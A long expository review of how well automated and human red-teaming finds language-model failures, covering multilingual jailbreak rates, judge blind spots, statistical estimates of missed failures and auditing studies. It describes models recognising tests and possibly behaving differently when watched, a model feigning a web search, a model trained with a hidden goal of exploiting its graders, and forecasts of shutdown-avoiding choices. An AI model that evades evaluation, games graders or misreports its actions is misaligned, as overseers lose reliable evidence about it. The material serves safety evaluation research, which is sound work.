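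The researchers tested six models but left the two smallest, which did worst, out of their detailed analysis. For the other four, 21% of English conversations had produced an unsafe reply after one turn, and 36% had after five. In Japanese, the figures were 34% and 62%. The paper's headline figure of up to 195% more failures comes from comparing five-turn Japanese conversations with one-turn English ones, so it combines the effects of language and length. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, had the lowest five-turn rate in English, 27%, but its rate in Japanese was 65%. Meta does not officially support Japanese for this model, though the model can converse in it.

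Singhania and colleagues conclude that models become more vulnerable as a conversation gets longer. Their measure can't establish this, because it counts a conversation as a failure if any reply so far was unsafe, so the failure rate can't fall as turns are added. If every turn carried an independent 21% risk, 69% of conversations would have failed by the fifth turn. The actual figure was 36%, which is compatible with later turns being safer than the first. A one-turn test would still miss the failures that appear only later.

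Tests can also leave out the software around a model. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had a new model write the next reply in conversations that users had held with an older one. One failure they looked for was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but after release the rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test environment and the real product.

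### Failures that the judge does not recognise

Singhania and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their main judge, but also tried Meta's Llama Guard 3. Failure rates were four to five times lower with Llama Guard as the judge. The researchers read some of the conversations and found that Llama Guard had missed many unsafe replies. Both judges read English, so unfamiliar languages don't explain the difference.

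Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested how well 15 models judge conversations in African languages. They started with questions by 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers and religious leaders. One question concerned a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for a chatbot. Other models then wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate put the rules and conversations into African languages, ten of which remained in the final set. The judges had to tell which conversations broke the rules. The table gives F1 scores for four of them, where 100 is perfect:

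| Judge | All in English | Only the conversation translated | Rules and conversation translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |

All of the 15 models except PolyGuard scored lower when everything was translated than when it was in English. Llama Guard 3 scored poorly even in English, partly because it applies its own fixed categories of harm instead of the rules written for each case. For gpt-oss-safeguard, translating the rules lowered its score more than translating the conversation did, which suggests that testers should leave the rules in English.

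Some of the decline may come from bad translations. A program discarded translations with low quality scores, but the researchers set its threshold with the help of only four native speakers, who each checked 20 examples in one language. Machine translation also rarely produces the slang and mixing of languages found in real conversations, so judges might do worse in practice than they did in these tests.

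An average score also doesn't show which failures a judge misses. A judge that catches 80% of failures might catch four out of five instances of every kind, or every instance of four kinds and none of a fifth. A larger suite will eventually reveal all five kinds with the first judge, but will never reveal the fifth kind with the second.

### Blind spots that models share

Adding more judges helps only if they miss different failures. If three judges each miss 20% of failures and their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.8%. If they all miss the same failures, the three together still miss 20%.

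Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation between the errors of ten model judges. It averaged 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.8, so even a thousand judges with this correlation would provide less information than five independent ones.

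Using the best available models does not solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions, with more shared errors among accurate models and among those with the same developer or underlying architecture. Using a different kind of judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one of the models built specifically to make such decisions. Some of those may not be errors, since the human raters who supplied the correct answers sometimes disagreed.

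These studies are strong evidence that judges share blind spots. They don't measure whether a proposer fails to write the inputs that a target handles badly, but this seems likely when both models lack the same knowledge. A model that has never encountered the medicine's nickname is unlikely to use it in a test, and may misunderstand a parent who uses it.

### Tests that the target recognises

So far, t has been the chance that the target fails during a test, which may differ from its chance of failing in real use. Suppose a model fails in 10% of real conversations of a certain kind, but recognises 80% of tests and never fails a test it recognises. It will fail in only 2% of tests, and testers will underestimate the failure rate by a factor of five.

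Models are good at telling tests from real conversations when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use to 12 models and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether the output would serve a user or receive a score. The chance that a randomly chosen test got a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than those companies' older ones.

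Williams and colleagues found an even larger difference. GPT-5.2 classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Judging by its reasoning, it relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of these tests were not machine-written, so the problem isn't limited to automatic generation.

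A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, and may not change its behaviour if it does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so, and acting on it. In 1.2% to 26.8% of cases in Williams and colleagues' alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. By contrast, the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a model that mentioned being tested about as often in most of its developer's safety tests as in real use. The exception was a test of attempts to get round its rules, where the model sometimes pointed out the attempt.

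Such counts can miss cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models and reports that, for each one, a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity. This shows that the models represent some difference between the two kinds of prompt, though that difference may not affect their behavior.

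The evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), which Li and colleagues cite, changing the internal activity associated with test recognition changed safety-related behaviour, including how often models complied with harmful requests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that behaviour changed little when reasoning models said they were being tested. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to have recognised the test.

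Unrealistic tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes tests of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave cut measured sabotage to nearly zero. Evaluators who know only that a model recognised a test therefore can't tell whether the result is too high or too low.

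### Harms missing from the threat model

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, argues that contests between human and automated testers leave out the most important question. They measure how well a tester searches a fixed threat model, and automation does this better than people. But a search has no means of discovering that the list of harms is incomplete. Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, calls the distance between the population a threat model describes and the population that uses the system the *threat-model coverage gap*. He makes three claims:

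1. A threat model reflects the people who wrote it. At present this mostly means English, American and British law, and Western institutions.
2. Tests built from a list rarely reveal harms that the list leaves out.
3. Automation can't close the gap from inside the list, because noticing a missing harm usually takes familiarity with the places where it occurs.

He supports this with cases from other fields in which the tests were sound for what they covered. In 1993, the security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that criminals had almost always exploited faulty installations and careless procedures, while academic cryptographers had concentrated on the mathematics of encryption. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen, mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times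 as often in Black patients as in white patients.

Gaikwad accepts that incidents after release can help developers learn about harms their tests missed, but says that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news. Developers who quickly fix the problems they hear about will still miss harms that victims can't get reported.

To check whether the gap still exists, Gaikwad tested Llama 3.1 8B with 75 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. He gave the model the English originals and machine translations into five languages, then used a small version of Llama Guard 3 to classify the replies. "Contextual" requests come with background material, while "standard" ones stand alone.

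| Language | Standard, unsafe out of 50 | Contextual, unsafe out of 25 | Total out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The model gave 35 unsafe replies in 375 attempts (9.3%) in the five other languages, and none in English. Gaikwad calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 800 experiments. That calculation treats the 375 attempts as independent, although they are 75 requests, each translated into five languages. But chance is an unlikely explanation even for Swahili alone. If the model were equally safe in Swahili and English, the probability that all eight unsafe replies in the two languages would be in Swahili is 1/2⁸, or 0.4%.

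The numbers for each language are too small to rank the languages. The judge is a more serious weakness. No native speaker checked its labels. Even if every reply were safe, the judge would produce about the same result by wrongly flagging one reply in eleven in the other languages and none in English. It may also have missed unsafe replies in English, as a larger version of the judge did in Singhania and colleagues' experiments.

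Gaikwad also excluded 25 copyright requests, on which the model did fail in English by reproducing song lyrics. He excluded them because the model couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, which is a sensible reason, but he seems to have made the decision after seeing the results.

He describes the experiment as an existence proof and suggests reading the numbers as a lower bound, because machine translation loses slang and local references. He cites the lower scores in UbuntuGuard as support. But those scores measure judges, and Abdullahi and colleagues also used machine translation. The true rate could be lower than 9.3% if the classifier raised many false alarms.

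### Can a model notice what is missing?

The experiment supports Gaikwad's first claim better than his third. Both it and MM-ART found familiar harms in other languages, and MM-ART used the same seven kinds of harm throughout. In both studies, people chose the languages and relied mostly on machine translation for the rest. A missing language is easy to add once someone thinks of it, and a model could probably suggest Hindi or Swahili if asked which languages a chatbot's users speak. A harm that exists only in one community is harder to add, and neither study looked for one.

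The third claim is also nearly true by definition, since neither an automated tester nor a person can go beyond a list while following orders to stay within it. A more useful question is whether a model can extend the list when told to.

There is some evidence that a language model can find categories that people have not listed. Jiang and colleagues sorted real requests to chatbots into 17 categories and had GPT-4o look for others. They report 314 new ones, though these are kinds of request rather than kinds of harm. Williams and colleagues had a model examine simulated conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They say that this would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, but they checked this afterwards and for only one, fairly common failure. Perez and colleagues used a model to extend a list of groups that a chatbot might insult,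 though some of its suggestions were absurd.

In the first two cases, the models could find missing entries because they had records of what people ask. This answers part of Gaikwad's argument but not his point about reporting, because the records also omit some people. Jiang and colleagues kept only English requests that a filter classified as non-toxic, so their categories can't include anything people ask only in Yoruba. Williams and colleagues left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

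Gaikwad says he would give up his third claim if an automated tester confined to an English-centred list found local harms as often as people from the places concerned. A fairer test would let the model extend the list and use the same records and background material as the people. None of the studies he cites makes that comparison. UbuntuGuard comes closest to showing local people and a model working together, since local experts supplied the questions and GPT-5 turned them into rules, but it doesn't show what GPT-5 would have produced without the experts.

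### What people miss

Human testers have the same difficulty with unfamiliar harms. Gaikwad cites a 2024 study by Weidinger and colleagues, which found that testers catch the failures their background prepares them to expect. The cryptographers who overlooked careless bank procedures were experts whose training had focused them on mathematics. Adding people from one more country or profession widens the search, but they will also miss failures their background hasn't prepared them for.

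People also cover a list of harms unevenly. Testers wrote 117 opening messages for MM-ART, including 47 about misinformation and only six about privacy. The proposer models wrote the same number for each of the seven kinds of harm. The human messages varied more in wording and meaning, but Singhania and colleagues acknowledge that a single group of people wrote them, which may have limited their range.

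Rare triggers are even harder for people to find by chance. If human testers used the medicine's nickname as often as real users do, once in 10,000 messages, a set of 117 test messages would have about a 1% chance of including it. A Swahili-speaking nurse might think of the nickname immediately if she were one of the testers.

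## How can testers estimate what was missed, and where are people needed?

Testers can sometimes estimate how many failures they missed, or how often those failures would occur, even though they can't list them. Some of the methods come from ecology, because ecologists never catch every species in a forest. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) describes how Corbet trapped butterflies in Malaya and wanted to know how many new species another two years would bring. His table of counts included 118 species caught only once, 74 caught twice, and 44 caught three times. A formula by Good and Toulmin takes the number of species caught once, subtracts the number caught twice, adds the number caught three times, and keeps alternating. Using the fifteen counts in Corbet's table, it estimates 75 new species.

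The formula works badly over longer periods. If the next period is t times as long as the first, the formula multiplies the number of species caught i times by tⁱ. For four more years, t is 2, and the same fifteen numbers give 8,388 new species, which is absurd. Statisticians have found ways to reduce these swings, but a forecast far beyond the original sample still needs stronger assumptions.

### Failures seen only once

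Testers can treat each type of failure as a species. Suppose a proposer model writes 10,000 questions for a chatbot, and 400 replies are failures. They belong to 60 types, 12 of which occurred only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure will be of a new type is

s/n = 12/400 = 3%

where s is the number of types seen exactly once and n is the number of failures. Dividing by the 10,000 questions instead gives the chance that the next question will reveal a new type, 0.12%.

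This works because exactly 12 of the 400 failures are of a type that doesn't occur among the other 399. A failure that arrives after 399 others therefore has about a 3% chance of being of a new type. This estimates how often unseen types would turn up, but not how many there are, since that 3% could come from one type or a thousand very rare ones.

Böhme (*STADS*, 2018) applied this reasoning to fuzzers, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. Software may still have faults after a fuzzer has run for a week without finding any. If every distinct behaviour, harmless or not, counts as a species, an undiscovered fault would be a new species. The chance that the next input reveals any new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it exposes a fault (*Assurances in Software Testing*, 2018). Someone testing a chatbot would likewise have to sort the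 harmless replies into types. If they recorded only failures and found none, s would be zero and so would the estimate, however few questions they had asked.

The calculation assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, but many testers adapt their inputs to earlier results. Böhme checked the estimates with AFL, a fuzzer that builds on its earlier successes. He ran it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging for language-model testers that adapt, although most of them produce far fewer inputs than fuzzers do.

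The estimate also depends on how people group the failures. If they count every rewording as a separate type, almost every type occurs once and the tests look very incomplete, whereas ten broad categories would probably each occur many times and make the tests look finished.

The most serious limit is that the estimate applies only to the tester that produced the failures. The proposer with mode collapse that found one fault 1,000 times would have seen no fault type exactly once, so its estimate would be zero. That is correct for this proposer, which would probably find nothing new in another 1,000 attempts, but the target model could still have other faults.

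### Counting what users encounter

*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) uses data from people trying a trial version of a product to estimate the chance that the next defect a user runs into is one nobody has seen before. The estimate is s/n, where s is the number of defects that came up exactly once and n is the total number of times users ran into a defect. It automatically gives more weight to common defects than to obscure ones.

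They call s/n a conservative upper bound, which is true only on average. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%. But the estimate was below the true value in 47% of the samples, and in those cases a developer with only that sample would be overconfident. The researchers point to other formulas that allow for this sampling error.

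The data must also record every encounter, for example through automatic crash reports. Public bug lists are unsuitable because most users don't report problems, and a list usually has one entry per bug, so every bug would appear to have occurred once and s/n would be 100%. Chatbot failures are harder to record than crashes because a user who is given a wrong dose may never know it.

The estimate applies only to the current version of the product. Suppose a health chatbot refuses every question about children's medicines. Users encounter this fault often, so it adds nothing to s. Once the developers fix it, the chatbot starts to answer, and some of the doses it gives may be wrong. The old estimate didn't cover these errors because no user could have reached them. The developers therefore need new data after each fix.

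Tests built from real conversations, like counts of real encounters, reflect how often users meet each fault. Suppose fault A occurs in one machine-written test in 100 but only one real conversation in a million, and these rates are reversed for fault B. A developer who relies on the machine-written tests will fix A first, even though users meet B 10,000 times as often.

Real conversations also look less like tests, as Williams and colleagues found with GPT-5.2. But if the tools and settings around the model are unrealistic, a forecast can be far too low, as theirs was for calculator hacking. Testers also have no past conversations to use for a new product or a new group of users.

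### Comparing two testers

*Capture–recapture* estimates the number of unseen types from the overlap between two testers. It takes its name from a way of counting animals, and epidemiologists use it to find out how many cases are missing from their registers. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses it to estimate unreported deaths from official and church records. If a deaths appear in both sources, b only in the official records and c only in the church records, the estimated number missing from both is

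b · c / a

Suppose people find 40 types of failure in a chatbot, a model finds 120, and 20 are in both sets. Then a is 20, b is 20 and c is 100, so the estimate is 100 missing types, or 240 in total with the 140 known ones. The estimate assumes that the model, which found half of the people's 40 types, also found half of all types. Its 120 types would then be half of 240.

Luck alone makes this figure rough. An overlap of 15 would have given 320 types and an overlap of 25 would have given 192.

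The larger problem is the assumption that the testers are independent, so that a type one tester finds is no more or less likely to be among the other's. The table shows two ways in which this can fail:

| Situation | True number of types | Found by people | Found by model | Found by both | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testers | 240 | 40 | 120 | 20 | 240 |
| Both find mainly the easy types | 400 | 110 | 110 | 67 | 181 |
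| Each has a speciality | 200 | 70 | 70 | 12 | 408 |

In the middle row, each tester finds 80% of the 100 easy types and 10% of the 300 hard ones. The testers don't influence each other, but both tend to find the easy types, so their results overlap heavily and the testing looks nearly complete. The estimate is 28 missing types, but the actual number is 247. *Estimating prevalence of post-war health disorders using multiple systems data* describes the same effect in lists of patients, which become dependent when some people are easier to record than others.

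In the last row, people find 60% of one hundred types and 10% of the other hundred, and the model does the reverse. Their findings overlap very little, so the estimate is twice the true number.

Failures that neither tester's prompts could trigger have no effect on the estimate. If the chatbot in the first row had another 160 failures that occur only in Swahili, and neither tester tried Swahili, the estimate would still be 240, but the true number would be 400.

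People and models probably share some blind spots but also have different strengths, so the estimate could be too high or too low. Two lists alone don't show which way it is off, and *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* cites a warning that researchers can't test the independence assumption directly. With three sources, they can at least model the dependence between pairs, as *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* describes. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using three or more.

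Software engineers have used capture–recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults inspectors missed in a document, according to a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* reports that the estimates tend to be too low on real software data, especially with fewer than four inspectors. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* finds that no version of the method is accurate enough with so few. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam propose correcting the estimate with a factor based on past experience.

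This suggests that a developer should compare at least four dissimilar testers. Two models from the same company may be too similar to count as separate testers. In the Bohol study, two sets of official records depended on each other so strongly that the researchers merged them into one source.

### Forecasting from near misses

Good–Turing and capture–recapture both need observed failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wanted to forecast a failure that hasn't happened yet. They use the fact that a language model can respond differently each time it receives the same query, for example by refusing 999 times and complying once. They call the share of responses that show the unwanted behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*, p. A set of queries can therefore contain near misses even if a single response to each was harmless.

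The method extrapolates from the worst near misses:

1. Estimate p for each query in a small set, say 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the share of queries with a score of at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to a larger n to predict the worst query among, for example, 100,000.

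The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It means that each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same constant. If the worst query in 100 has a p of 0.01% and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 0.1%, −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives a p of 0.56% for the worst query in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

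Small probabilities also add up. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%, although no single query looks dangerous.

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. Their method, which fits a curve to the ten worst queries, underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries did so 72% of the time.

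In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some query would succeed in more than half of attempts. The researchers also forecast how often a model would pick power-seeking or shutdown-avoiding answers to multiple-choice questions under various standing instructions. The method again outperformed the simpler one, though a model's choice between two options may not match what it does with real tools.

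The forecasts can also help a tester with a fixed budget decide whether to buy a few queries from an expensive proposer model or many from a cheap one. Choosing by forecast was right in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. It was right in 79% of cases where the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

In all these experiments, the "deployment" queries came from the same machine-written pool as the test queries. Jones and colleagues say they did not study what happens when users ask different things, and they note that attackers may adapt. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test set, but a popular model receives billions of queries.

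The method also needs near misses to extrapolate from. If a chatbot gives the wrong dose only when parents use a local nickname for a medicine, questions without the nickname may show no rise in p, and the line through the ten worst of them would not predict the failure. So the forecasts seem useful for failures that become gradually more likely across similar queries, such as compliance with harmful requests, and much less useful for failures with a single unusual trigger.

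### Planting a known fault

Another approach is to plant faults in a model and check whether testers who don't know about them can find them. If they find eight of ten planted faults and 40 genuine ones, the estimated number of genuine faults is 40/0.8, or 50. This is capture–recapture again, with the planted faults in place of one tester's list. It assumes that the planted faults are as hard to find as the genuine ones. Using only ten planted faults also makes the estimate imprecise, since testers with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97% could plausibly find eight.

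The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, which was to get high scores from the automatic graders used in its training, even where those graders scored wrongly. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the goal. The team that failed could only exchange messages with the model, while the others could also examine its internal numbers and training data. Most of the automated testers described so far can also only exchange messages with the model they test.

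Later in 2025, an Anthropic team that again included Marks and Treutlein gave the same problem to an automated investigator (*Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*). The investigator identified the hidden goal in 13% of its runs. The rate rose to 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many separate investigations.

Bloom's success with nine of ten odd traits, by contrast, came from an easier test. Gupta and colleagues specified which trait to measure, so Bloom only had to distinguish the altered models from the unaltered ones. Its high success rate therefore does not show that a tester can discover a fault nobody has described.

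Planted faults have an advantage over the statistical estimates because researchers know the right answer. If a tester misses an obvious planted fault, its clean report on another model is weak evidence that the model has no faults. But a tester that finds the planted faults may still miss others, because researchers can only plant faults they have thought of.

### Measures for a generated suite

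No single number can replace these checks, because a suite can do well on one measure and badly on another. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, propose six:

- *Discovery rate*: the number of distinct, confirmed failures found per unit of time.
- *Coverage*: how many of the chosen categories of harm contain at least one failure.
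- *Severity*: how much damage the failures could do.
- *False positive rate*: the share of reported failures that experts reject when they check a sample.
- *Reproducibility*: whether the failure occurs again in repeated trials.
- *Novelty*: how far the failure lies from the starting examples and from public benchmarks.

They tried this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with six categories of harm. The search found 47 failures across all six categories. When they removed the requirement to cover the categories, it found 44, but in only two categories. Removing the requirement for varied prompts reduced the total to 39 and the number of novel failures from 12 to 6.

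The search also had diminishing returns, so a longer run of the same search would have added little. It found 47 failures with a limit of 1,000 prompts, 49 with a limit of 2,000, and 52 with no limit. The reported efficiency implies that the unlimited search took about 4,700 prompts.

Wei and colleagues also report that three experts found only 12 failures with the same number of queries. This is weak evidence about people in general, because the researchers designed both the search and the rubric they used to judge it, and the comparison covers few experts and one main model.

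Their combined score illustrates the danger of merging such measures. It gives each failure marks from 1 to 10 and calculates

F = 0.4 · severity + 0.2 · breadth + 0.2 · novelty + 0.2 · reproducibility

A failure counts as "high-severity" if F is at least 7. Suppose a failure has the maximum severity and a novelty of 8, but occurs rarely and only with one wording, so that breadth and reproducibility are both 2. Its score is 6.4, below the threshold. The formula downgrades a rare catastrophic failure, the kind that Jones and colleagues set out to forecast. Reporting the measures separately is safer.

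A failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts will usually not recur in ten repeat trials, but a service that handles a billion queries a day could produce it many times. It therefore makes more sense to estimate how often a failure occurs than to discard failures that don't occur every time.

### A model proposes and a person steers

All these measures depend on someone deciding whether a test is valid and which failures belong together. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) describes a tool called AdaTest, in which GPT-3 writes the tests because people are slow at writing them, and a person judges the results, which people can do quickly.

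One round works as follows:

1. The person chooses a topic that already contains a few tests, such as neutral statements about immigration that a sentiment classifier shouldn't label negative.
2. The program shows GPT-3 about seven of these tests, favouring those the target model came closest to failing, and GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 more.
3. The target model responds to all of them, and the program sorts the tests by how badly it did.
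4. The person reads only the top few, keeps the valid ones and sorts them into narrower topics. These tests guide the next round.

A person needs to judge the tests because an invalid test can appear to reveal a failure. Microsoft's classifier labelled "I am a racial minority" as negative, which is a real failure. It also labelled "I'm tired of being silenced" as negative, but that label was correct, so the person rejected the test. Over several rounds, the search moves towards failures that the person considers genuine.

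In the first user study, ten people with a background in machine learning tested a commercial sentiment classifier and GPT-2. Each person spent eight minutes on each of eight tasks, half with AdaTest and half with CheckList, an earlier tool in which people write templates. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest.

In the second study, 24 people without technical training looked for harmless political statements that a content filter would label toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote the statements themselves. But they always used AdaTest second, after five minutes of practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could account for a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave a fourfold gain.

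This study is also relevant to Gaikwad's argument that testers need to be familiar with the people a system affects. Half of the participants were progressives and half were conservatives, and each wrote statements for both sides. Additional raters from each side then judged whether they might post the statements written for their side. They accepted statements twice as often when the writer belonged to their side as when the writer was pretending to. A model's suggestions did not make up for the writers' lack of familiarity with the other side.

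AdaTest also shows why testing must continue after a repair. When the researchers trained a classifier to label neutral statements about immigration as neutral, it started to give "I oppose the Muslim ban" the same label. Another round of testing found this mistake, and a further repair corrected it.

These studies measure how much a model helps people by comparing those who have its help with those who don't. None of them includes a model working alone, so we can't tell from them how much the person contributes. A person had to discard the many invalid tests GPT-3 wrote, though a newer model would probably write fewer. Models' advantage in writing has presumably grown since 2022, but better writing may not supply the knowledge that separates insiders from outsiders.

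People can also contribute ideas. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, a version of AdaTest that lets users tell the model in their own words what kind of test to write. Some users started with a suspicion and had the model write tests for it. Others started from a surprising failure the model had found and formed a theory about its cause. Users wrote more tests by hand in the first half of the session and relied more on the model in the second.

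### Deciding what counts as a failure

At DEF CON 2024, a hacker conference, participants in a public red-teaming event had to find ways in which a model departed from its documentation. They had to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad response. They used Inspect, a tool from the UK's AI Safety Institute that automates repeated testing, but a team of judges still worked all weekend to assess the reports by hand. CSET (2024), the Georgetown research centre, concluded that such tools save time but can't help users decide which kinds of failure to test for, and that what counts as harm is often subjective and uncertain.

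CSET was writing about tools that mainly repeat and record tests. Language models can now suggest harms that a developer hasn't listed, so CSET's point no longer holds in its simplest form. But the developer still has to decide whether a chatbot that gives blunt medical advice is rude, helpful or dangerous. Finding blunt replies more often doesn't answer that question, which depends on who uses the chatbot and what they stand to lose.

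OpenAI made such a decision after outside testers talked to GPT-4o. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the testers noticed the model sometimes imitated the user's voice when it replied. OpenAI then decided that the model should use only its preset voices, and built automated tests that detect any other voice. Once people had noticed the problem and defined the correct behaviour, a program could check any number of replies for it.

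OpenAI chooses its testers according to the open questions about a model. It prioritized areas such as the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. After the tests, staff sort the findings into those that break an existing policy, those that don't, and those that need a new policy. The testers' prompts can then seed a larger test suite. For DALL-E 3, GPT-4 wrote more prompts like the testers', and a classifier based on GPT-4 checked whether the system refused or rewrote the improper requests.

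This approach adds many new wordings of the prompts people found, but the resulting test suite will mostly cover the harms those people thought of.

Ahmad and colleagues list six limits of external red teaming:

- The results go out of date when the developer changes the model.
- The work is expensive, and smaller organizations may not be able to afford it.
- Testers who spend their days with harmful material may suffer psychological harm.
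- A newly discovered way round a model's safeguards can help attackers if it leaks.
- Testers who get early access to a model may gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business.
- As models become more capable, testers need more knowledge to judge whether a response is dangerous.

The paper supports the value of outside testers with examples that OpenAI selected. These show that people can find new kinds of failure, but not how often they find them or how many they miss. Ahmad and colleagues expect automated methods to ease some of the limits by sparing people much of the harmful material and leaving their time for the most valuable areas. Automation helps less with the last limit, the need for expert knowledge. If only a few virologists can tell whether an answer about a virus is dangerous, an automated tester that produces 10,000 such answers gives them more to read, and a judge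 model can replace them only to the extent that they have checked its verdicts.
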